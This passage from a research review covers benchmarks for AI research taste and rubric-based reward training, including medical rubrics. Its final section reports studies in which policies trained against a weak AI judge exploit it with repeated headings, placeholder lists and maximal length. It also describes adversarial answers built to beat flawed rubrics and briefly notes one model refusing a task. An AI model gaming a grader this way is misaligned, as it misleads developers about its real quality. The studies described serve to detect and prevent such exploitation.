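Citations also favor certain kinds of work. *TastyBench*, another test of research taste, ranks papers by how fast they accumulate citations. It cites as one advantage that this measure favors efficiency improvements that other researchers can use quickly. That is reasonable for judging which papers sped up the field, but it counts against work that takes years to prove useful. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers get few citations at first, and the papers in their 2025 test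 had had at most about 19 months to collect any.

Citations therefore measure a paper's reception well and its early usefulness fairly well, but they are weak evidence that the paper is right or that its question was the best one to ask.

### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues then used the judge as a grader to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. During training, the model wrote eight ideas for each paper. The smaller judge, which has 4 billion parameters and had scored 77.3% on the main test, compared every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward was its win rate.

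Three AI models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) compared ideas from the larger of two policies after training with ideas from its earlier version. By majority vote, they preferred the trained version's ideas in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers dated from after the training period. No scientist rated the ideas for these results, and nobody carried out the ideas.

A control experiment makes the result less impressive. When Tong and colleagues used a version of the small judge that hadn't been trained on citations as the grader, the policy still won 73.0% of comparisons. So nearly three quarters of the original lead over an even split didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. Optimizing against almost any reasonable AI judge may make ideas look better to other AI judges.

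The reference score wasn't very independent either. The three models judged the same thing as the training judge: which of two "papers" would get more citations if both came out at the same time. As a panel, they chose correctly for 84.4% of published pairs, but nobody had written those abstracts to score well with an AI judge. The trained policy was also compared against these three models in a further test, where it won 54.2% of comparisons on average, up from 30.3% before training.

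Another problem is that the abstracts are written as though the research were finished. One proposes a new way to train models on verifiable tasks and reports that it found more correct answers in mathematics, coding and science, though nobody had run those experiments. The untrained policy's abstracts also contained invented results, so this need not have favored either side, but the judges were still partly comparing claims about fictional experiments. Gemini 3 Pro chose the trained policy's idea partly because it was "better-branded".

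The experiment shows that citation data can supply a training signal for an open-ended task. We don't yet know whether the trained model produces better ideas, and as Tong and colleagues say, the next step is to carry some of them out.

### Predicting which method works

Results from public leaderboards, which list different methods' scores on a standard test, depend less on popularity. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used leaderboards for language tasks to create 11,488 pairs of methods. A language model described each method without giving its name or results, and people checked the descriptions in the test set. The task was to predict which method in each pair had scored higher on a particular benchmark.

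A model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% of the test pairs right after training on the answers. GPT-5, without such training, got 61.1%. An earlier paper, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), found a similar result. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 that could look up papers reached 77%, while OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. The fine-tuned system also beat 25 human experts by a large margin on language-processing ideas.

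This finding and the work of Si and colleagues suggest that even experts have weak intuitions about which untested ideas will work, and that a model can do better by learning from thousands of recorded results. The general-purpose models in these comparisons all date from 2025, so current ones may need less help.

A model may be able to guess the better method in a pair from how modern its description sounds, because newer methods usually beat older ones. Mule and colleagues tested for this shortcut and for similar ones based on length and position, and report that their models were robust to them. Leaderboards also contain few outright failures, because people mostly publish methods that worked. A higher score shows that a method is better on that benchmark, but not that the benchmark is worth improving on.

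### Directing experiments

All these tests involve judging someone else's idea. TasteVal, released in October 2026 by Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe, instead has a model run a small research project and measures how quickly the model gets results.

The model being tested, called the *Researcher*, decides which experiment to run and describes it in words. A second model, the *Coder*, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers shouldn't come from programming skill. The Researcher reads the report, plans the next experiment and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing time on one GPU or 120 hours have passed.

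The eight tasks all come from AI development. Sherburn and Jaffe keep them secret so that models can't train on them, but they describe one they didn't use. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text as well as possible. The Researcher could balance the languages, filter out spam or repeat the best documents, but it has time to try only some of these options.

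Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same Coder and budgets. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

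The comparison uses the worse of the two final scores, and the run that finished with it is counted as taking its whole time budget. If the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours and the model reaches 1.0 after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model instead finishes at 0.7 after 40 hours, and the expert passed 0.7 after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3x and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and results vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the tasks. Still, the whole interval is above 1, so Opus 5.5 probably uses computing time better than the best of a few experts on tasks like these. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for the experts' runs.

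The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Sherburn and Jaffe are more confident in this trend than in any single model's figure. But the quality of the final results, ignoring how long they took, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The two trends can differ because late improvements take longer. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.95 after 20 hours and needs another 20 hours to reach 1.0. A model that finishes at 0.95 after 40 hours gets a multiplier of 20/40, or 0.5x, while one that finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours gets 1x. The second model's multiplier is twice as high, but its score is only about 5% better. So the 3-month figure doesn't mean that models' research results are becoming twice as good every 3 months.

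Sherburn and Jaffe also warn that they chose tasks that are quick and easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. Research at the leading companies uses far more computing power and rarely has such a clear measure of progress, so the multiplier there could be lower.

### Is this taste or metric optimization?

Whether TasteVal measures taste depends on the definition of taste. Sherburn and Jaffe define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. They say TasteVal covers only the last two, which they call *experimental taste*. A reader could object that it measures how well a model raises a number, which isn't what people usually mean by taste.

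The objection holds against using TasteVal as evidence about research taste in general, because every task supplies the problem and the Researcher never has to judge whether it is worth solving.

The objection is much weaker against experimental taste. Even with a fixed goal, the Researcher must choose which of countless possible experiments to try next, and there is no complete list of criteria for that choice. Choosing a move in chess also takes judgment, although the goal of the game is fixed.

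Sherburn and Jaffe tested how much the models depend on a visible score. They made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method and the validation results, so the Researcher was told only that its final work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts could still see their own scores. In almost every run without a visible score, the models built their own test sets, as a human researcher might. These results suggest that a clear metric helps a lot, but that the models keep some of their skill without one.

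An AI model classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions to check for new ideas. Many tuned a known recipe, others combined or modified published methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so this result doesn't prove that the models lack taste. Forty hours on one GPU may favor good use of known methods, in which case TasteVal can't show whether the models or the experts would be better at inventing new ones.

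The transcripts show a weakness in how models interpret results. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

### Proposing what a field does next

*IdeaTaste*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has models choose the problem as well. It collected the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. AI agents searched this literature and wrote more than 90,000 research proposals, which *IdeaTaste* compared with 11,566 papers that people published in the same areas between January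 and August 2026.

The study measured citation overlap by dividing the number of sources that a proposal and a paper share by the number of distinct sources cited across both. If each cites 20 sources and they have 8 in common, the overlap is 8/32, or 0.25. For each proposal, only the closest matching paper counts, and for each paper, only the closest matching proposal.

To compare ideas, a language model summarized each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. An AI judge then decided whether two documents agreed on each heading, and rarer matches counted for more. In machine learning systems, 28% of human papers share a problem with another human paper but only 4% share an approach, so a matching approach counted about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

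Human papers seldom match each other, so the agents' scores are given as a percentage of the rate at which human papers do, called the human level here. On average, the agents reached 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level for ideas is only 11–14%, so the agents' actual score on ideas is about 2%.

Part of this gap comes from factors other than taste. Each group of agents wrote 300 proposals, while the human papers had between 1,135 and 5,187 others to match. Enlarging some groups to the size of the human literature improved the scores only slightly. Humans also had more recent information, an advantage that is harder to remove. Somebody publishing in August 2026 could have read papers, used models and heard rumors from earlier that year, while the agents' search stopped at 2025.

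The six models are also mostly small ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They don't include the leading models that did best on TasteVal, so the 18% figure may greatly understate what current AI can do.

AI agents chose the same problems as human researchers much more often than they chose the same approaches. For example, some large models are divided into parts called experts, and only a few run at a time. Fetching an expert that isn't already in memory is slow. One 2026 paper retrains the component that chooses the experts so that it reuses recent ones. One AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need. Another used the same approach as the paper.

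### Is matching a community good taste?

Published papers show which ideas informed people thought were worth months of their own time, a more serious commitment than a rating. An agent that proposed in 2025 what many researchers chose to work on in 2026 would have been ahead of the field. But researchers follow fashions, and an agent that perfectly predicted their choices would propose only work that somebody was going to do anyway. It would miss the ideas that nobody else would have proposed, which might include the most valuable ones.

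IdeaTaste's appendix acknowledges that the closeness of a match doesn't establish whether quality is high or low. To assess quality directly, the researchers had 11 experienced reviewers rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told the source. Each document got two reviews. The table gives average scores out of 100, including those of two individual models.

| | 2026 papers | All AI proposals | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
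|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 50 | 39 | 51 | 14 |
| Presentation | 63 | 58 | 75 | 30 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 | 67 | 55 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 | 62 | 36 |
| Overall rating | 49 | 39 | 47 | 23 |

Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models but got the worst ratings by far. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet its overall ratings were close to those of the human papers. These averages are rough, with only 16 proposals per model, but they suggest that matching human ideas is a poor measure of quality. This may be because vague ideas are easier to match, since they contain fewer details that could differ.

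The researchers nevertheless conclude that proposals without a human counterpart are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. Their main evidence is expected success, where proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below the human papers and those without a match scored 26 points below. In overall rating, however, both groups scored 11 points below the human papers.

Reviewers are also poor judges of expected success, as Si and colleagues found when they compared ratings from before and after the experiments. The comparison between AI proposals and published papers may also favor the papers, because reviewers read the abstracts, and a published abstract usually reports that the method worked. The reviewers were not completely blind in practice either. They labeled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, and their suspicions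 may have affected their scores.

The review shows that the AI proposals were worse on average, but not that departing from what the community did made them worse.

### One name for different abilities

The best model in TasteVal needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert. But the agents in IdeaTaste reached less than a fifth of the human level, and most of the models in TASTE couldn't be distinguished from guessing. These results conflict partly because the papers tested different models, but much of the conflict comes from using "taste" for several abilities that don't necessarily occur together.

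Scientific Judge predicts how scientists will receive research, which requires knowing what they want. Past citations already provide hundreds of thousands of examples to learn from. A model can become good at this prediction without being able to do research, just as a bookseller can predict bestsellers without being able to write one.

TasteVal tests the ability to learn from experiments when the goal is fixed. The Researcher doesn't need to be very good at predicting results, because it finds out within hours if it is wrong and can try something else. In a separate test, Sherburn and Jaffe asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models closed only about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, that the score would be the same as last time, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Prediction had improved slowly and steadily since GPT-4 Turbo,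 while the compute multiplier rose sharply.

Choosing a direction offers no such feedback. The agents in IdeaTaste had to commit to a problem and an approach without running anything, and the researchers in TASTE had to rate proposals under the same constraint. Hall and Myers found a similar split within a single study, with recent models doing well at design but not at choosing valuable questions.

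IdeaTaste found that its agents matched the problems humans chose more often than the approaches they took, but this is only weak evidence that models are bad at design. A problem usually has many reasonable approaches, and a good one that no human chose counts as a miss. Human papers rarely match each other's approaches either.

Developers can also train some of these abilities more easily than others. Citation records and quick experiments supply many training rewards, while the results of choosing a research direction take a long time to arrive.

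Sherburn and Jaffe put their growth rate into a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of simulations in which improving research taste alone makes AI progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The 88% figure assumes that the ability to choose problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure, is improving as quickly as the ability to design experiments. If it is improving more slowly, as Hall and Myers's results suggest, the figure is too high.

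## Turning judgment into written rubrics

Developers can't wait years to learn whether a model's advice was good, so they can instead ask experts what they look for in good work, write the answers down as a rubric and train the model to score well on it. This replaces one hard judgment with many easier ones, but it leaves out whatever the rubric's author didn't think of.

### From an expert's judgment to a reward

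The training data for *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, includes a question about how much acid-neutralizing sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer uses his weight and a blood test to calculate a full dose of 780 milliequivalents (mEq, a unit for dissolved salts), but recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous.

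An answer to this question gets its reward in four steps:

1. A language model reads the question and the reference answer and writes a list of criteria. Experts can also write the list themselves.
2. The model labels each criterion by importance. Gunjal and colleagues gave the labels fixed weights: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.
3. An AI judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0).
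4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the total:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is its mark. Judges often mark the criteria one at a time, because a good overall impression can otherwise raise every mark. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) marks each criterion separately to avoid such "halo effects", which psychologists first documented in human raters.

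The full rubric for the bicarbonate question has seven criteria. The table applies four of them to two invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full dose with the correct formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Mentions that the blood test shows severe acidity | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
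| **Reward** | | 2.0/3.0 = 0.67 | 3.0/3.0 = 1.00 |

A doctor would probably agree with this ranking, since both answers recommend the same dose and B also shows the calculation. Now suppose B adds a sentence advising the nurse to run the bicarbonate through the same drip line as the patient's calcium. The two react to form solid particles, which can block the line and injure the patient. The doctor would now prefer A, but A's reward stays at 0.67 and B's at 1.00 because no criterion covers calcium.

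Adding the missing criterion doesn't fully solve the problem. If the rubric had a pitfall criterion for this mistake, weighted 0.9, A would score 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, and B would score 3.0/3.9, or 0.77. B would still win, because the formula deducts slightly less for a dangerous instruction than for a missing calculation.

One remedy is to stop good marks from making up for a serious failure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion. This rule would put A below B's original version too, because A leaves out an essential calculation. The method therefore depends on labeling the right criteria as essential.

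### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

The best-known rubrics written by experts are those in HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a response's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. A physician who foresaw the calcium mistake could therefore assign it −10 points, enough to offset any single positive criterion.

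*GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians set these weights without clearly explaining why one point should count more than another. This matters because small changes in weight can change which answer wins, as the worked example shows.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to grade answers. To check its grading, physicians graded 29,511 answers themselves, giving 60,896 verdicts, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). They used only the 34 criteria that many conversations share, so the check doesn't cover the criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) adds that 94% of cases had verdicts from just two physicians and that no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can separate the physicians' mistakes from their lasting differences of opinion.

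A judge could match the physicians on every criterion and still miss errors that the rubric doesn't cover. To test for such gaps, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, took a model's answers to 500 HealthBench questions, had another model insert one medical error into a copy of each answer, and scored both versions with the physicians' rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the pairs and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

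The most common result was a tie, and sometimes the version with the error scored higher than the original. With each tie counted as half a win, the original answer won 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question instead of 11, the result was close to chance.

The rubrics missed some of the most serious errors. The reviewers agreed that wrong doses and wrong cut-off values could change treatment, yet these were among the errors caught least often. A physician can foresee that an answer might fail to send a patient to hospital, but not which of its many numbers will be wrong.

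Searching for evidence on each claim helps with errors of this kind. Among 380 pairs that had tied, a search-based checker flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims, so some may be real errors, but a reward built on this checker would probably penalize a lot of sound advice.

### The first training experiments

*Rubrics as Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested whether models learn from such lists. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. They used GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and compared five kinds of reward:

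- a rating from 1 to 10 with no criteria
- a rating from 1 to 10 by comparison with a reference answer
- a weighted sum over the same four general criteria for every question
- a weighted sum over criteria written for the particular question
- a rating from 1 to 10 by a judge that has read the criteria for the question

The last method did best. Compared with ratings without criteria, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 points to 26.2 counts as 31%. The method only slightly outperformed ratings with a reference answer.

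The larger gain, on HealthBench, is weaker evidence because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The test is still somewhat independent of the training, since physicians wrote its criteria and a language model wrote the training rubrics. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its 7% gain is more trustworthy, but a multiple-choice test can't show whether the model's open-ended answers improved.

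In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Machine-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

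The physicians' rubrics were no better for training than the machine-written ones, even though the test used rubrics from the same group of 262 physicians. This is encouraging for teams that can't afford to hire physicians to write rubrics. But both kinds of rubric have trouble with pitfall criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid. In another comparison, removing every pitfall criterion left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that machine-written pitfalls may be too vague, because writing good ones requires predicting a model's worst mistakes. Farrow and colleagues found the same difficulty with rubrics written by physicians.

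### Reference answers and verifiers

The table also shows that a reference answer helps a judge a great deal. Adding one to the plain rating raised the trained model's score by 7.8 points, and using one to write the rubric raised it by 3.9. Gunjal and colleagues also had judges of several sizes choose between clinician-approved answers and deliberately worsened copies of them. Rubrics improved every judge's accuracy, smaller judges gained most, and rubrics based on reference answers worked better than those written without them.

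But a judge given the reference answer may credit a response for content that appears only in the reference. Yu and colleagues tested this with a model that judges answers to questions about images. Giving it the target values left its accuracy on ordinary answers at about 95%, but raised its rate of undeserved credit from 11.5% to 15.7% on answers that never stated a final result, and from 18.0% to 22.4% on answers designed to fool it. Even an increase of a few points matters in training, because the policy can learn to exploit the judge's errors.

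Yu and colleagues therefore hide the correct answer from the language model wherever a program can do the comparison. Suppose a question asks for the time on a photographed clock and for an explanation. A language model extracts the stated time from the response without seeing the correct time, and a program compares the two. An AI judge marks the explanation, which no program can check. The reward combines both marks, so the method extends RLVR to tasks that a program can only partly check.

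Across 15 benchmarks, the untrained model averaged 73.5%. Ordinary RLVR raised this to between 76.4% and 77.4%, depending on the training data, and the combined rewards raised it to between 77.7% and 78.2%. The extra gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points is modest, but it is fairly good evidence because these tests are mostly scored against known answers. But Yu and colleagues chose the best saved version of each model by its average on the same benchmarks, which probably makes both methods look slightly better than they are.

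### Rubrics written by machines

Training needs a rubric for every question, so language models now write most of them. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (September 2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues tested whether such rubrics reward honesty when a question has no supportable answer. One task asks for the percentage probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, using only the supplied documents. The documents report no trials of prevention, so an honest answer has to explain that they don't provide enough evidence to calculate the figure. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", reasoning that the absence of trials meant zero probability. Under that rubric, an answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

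The benchmark has 169 tasks of this kind. For each one, a model writes a rubric, and Claude Opus 5 reads it and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to grade this answer and a prepared honest one. Opus 5 then checks its own answer against a list of permitted and prohibited claims that the model that wrote the rubric never saw. The rubric fails if Opus 5's answer breaks these rules and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

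Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks. Opus 5's rubrics failed least often (on 8% of tasks) and GPT-5.4-mini's most often (26%). On 45 especially hard tasks, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the list of permitted claims never failed on those 45, so sound rubrics were possible for them. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly, cutting Opus 5's failure rate on the hard tasks from 36% to 22%.

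The failure rate depends heavily on which model does the final check. Qin and colleagues reused the answers and scores from 45 attacks on Opus 5's rubrics and changed only the model that checked for prohibited claims. The failure rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are also deliberate traps, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary rubrics fail. And the attacker read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't do, though the policy may find the same faults by trial and error over thousands of attempts.

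Developers can run such attacks themselves and fix the rubric before training starts. In October, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, described an automated way to do this, called RubricArmor:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious flaw.
2. A separate judge confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
3. A repair model changes the rubric so that the flawed answer loses marks, and a reviewer model checks that the valid criteria survive.
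4. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no change.

In a simple example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacker's answer names Paris but places it in Asia, so the repaired rubric also checks the location.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics the same model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers. The rubrics hardly grew longer, so most of the improvement came from better criteria.

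Repairing the rubrics used in training helped the weaker model more than the stronger one. Qwen2.5-3B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 15.6% to 18.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics, or to 24.3% after training on repaired ones. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the corresponding figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, so they don't show what human experts would think. RubricArmor also depends on AI judges to recognize flaws. It could add a criterion about the calcium line only if the attacker produced that mistake and the judge identified it as dangerous.

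Even repaired rubrics don't rule out over-optimisation in long training.

### Does splitting quality into parts lose it?

All these repairs assume that the right list of criteria would capture quality. A deeper objection is that quality is a property of the whole work. An editor judges how a story's parts fit together, which scoring each part separately can't measure.

The objection is mathematically correct about weighted sums. Suppose a story gets better with a tragic ending and also with a comic one, but having both makes it worse than having either. Each feature needs a positive weight because each helps on its own, so the story with both always gets the highest score. The rubric's author could add a criterion that penalizes the combination, but would have to know which features clash, and ten features form 45 pairs.

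Some evidence for the objection comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers then either scored answers with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better of two answers. Their choices matched the intended order in 66.9% of pairs, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

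However, the better answers were usually longer. When the researchers reversed which answer was longer, they estimated that length was associated with about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. Without that share, the lawyers' choices would match the intended order in only about 56% of pairs, hardly more often than the rubrics did. This correction may go too far, because a legal answer that covers more exceptions is often both longer and better. The rubrics may also have been poorly suited to the test, since about three quarters of the marks on individual criteria were the same for both answers. These rubrics therefore worked badly here, but the study can't show that splitting quality into parts was the reason.

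Defenders of rubrics can reply that a judge doesn't have to add up weighted scores. It can read the criteria as reminders and then give one verdict on the whole, as in the most successful version of *Rubrics as Rewards*. It can also compare two drafts with the rubric at hand, as Motwani and colleagues have it do for creative writing. Either way, the judge can consider how the parts fit together, but developers can no longer see exactly how it reached its verdict.

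Another reply is to write the criteria after seeing the work. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists the important differences between two answers, then writes weighted criteria for them, following general principles that people can read and edit. The judge compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 (first answer much worse) to +2 (first answer much better), and a program takes the weighted average of the scores. If the first answer is slightly better on a criterion with weight 3 and much worse on one with weight 1, its score is (3 × 1 − 1 × 2) / 4, or +0.25, so it narrowly wins.

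This works well for faults that nobody foresaw. The calcium advice is an obvious difference between answers A and B, so the model could write a criterion for it on the spot. But it would miss a fault that both answers share, and the final score is still an average of separate parts.

A rubric can also include holistic criteria, such as "the argument is persuasive as a whole". These let the rubric assess the work as a whole but, like any criterion that names a quality without explaining it, leave the AI judge to decide what the quality means. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, training with four general criteria produced a worse model than training with criteria specific to each question. In the planted-error study, Farrow and colleagues found that judges favored the original answer 54% of the time with general criteria and 61% with specific ones.

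Splitting an answer into separate claims can make grading less accurate even when the question is purely factual. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared this method with judging the answer whole, where the task was to decide whether a reference text supports the answer. Four AI judges were 7 to 16 points more accurate on one dataset when they judged the answer whole, and 2 to 7 points more accurate on a second. On another, splitting did at least as well. I think the objection is right about adding up marks but much weaker against written criteria, which seem to help most when the judge can weigh them together.

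### Which work suits a rubric

Rubrics work best when experts can state in advance what a good answer must contain and a judge can check each item separately. Good examples are advice on when to see a doctor and following detailed instructions. Rubrics also help developers find the cause of a low score. *Autorubric* (2026) used separate marks for each criterion and found that an AI judge caught 70% of cases of brevity but only 14% of cases of verbosity, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

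Rubrics are less suitable for long, factual answers in which any number might be wrong, unless a separate check covers the facts. They are weakest where much of the value comes from how the parts fit together or from something unexpected, as in a story, a legal strategy or a new research idea. A rubric can still set a minimum standard, for example by rejecting a story that ignores the assignment or a proposal without a control experiment. But choosing the best of the drafts that pass requires comparing them as wholes.

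## What happens when models are trained hard against a grader

Several studies from 2026 tracked both a proxy score from a cheap AI judge and a reference score from more trusted AI judges during rubric-based training. In most of their runs against weak judges, the two scores diverged well before training ended.

### Two judges for one training run

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, the model answered questions from HealthBench-Hard, the difficult part of HealthBench, and two judges scored the answers against the physicians' rubrics. GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, gave the reference score.

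Both scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 percentage points. In a second run, on science questions, the reference score declined faster. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions, it fell 22 points from a peak of 67.5% within 600 steps.

A gap alone proves little, since Claude may be a stricter marker. The direction the scores move is more informative. Leaving noise aside, each judge's score is quality plus bias, as before. If both biases stay constant, any change in either score equals the change in quality, so the two scores must rise and fall together. Suppose quality goes from 40 to 50 and back to 45, GPT-4o-mini is always 20 points too generous, and Claude is always 10 points too harsh. GPT-4o-mini's proxy score is then 60, 70 and 65, and Claude's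 reference score is 30, 40 and 35. The gap stays at 30 points, and both scores fall at the end.

When one score rises while the other falls, at least one judge's bias must have changed during training, but the scores alone can't show which. Claude might score long answers too low, for example, and give the policy lower and lower scores as its answers grow. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this and looked at the answers. Late in training, these consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on science questions every answer ran to the length limit. It therefore seems much more likely that the policy learned to look well organized to GPT-4o-mini than that a bias in Claude's scoring explains the diverging scores.

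### A weak judge and a strong one

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these runs might only show the danger of using a poor grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B against either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference.

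Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions.

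Some undeserved credit would appear even if the policy exploited nothing, because borderline criteria are the most likely to flip from failed to passed. The rise in undeserved credit is the warning sign of exploitation, and it occurred only with the weak judge. HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The medical policy trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost about a fifth of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

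Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them, such as a drug's dose but not how long to take it.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied, or that lacked a required explanation.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the claim that the criterion required.

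GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the different types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. A better judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. Rubric writers could probably prevent many of the mistakes on compound criteria by splitting them into separate criteria.

The researchers also compared the AI judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, roughly the level at which human graders agree with each other. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. So the policy exploited one judge far more heavily than another, even though their scores on fixed answers differed by about five points.

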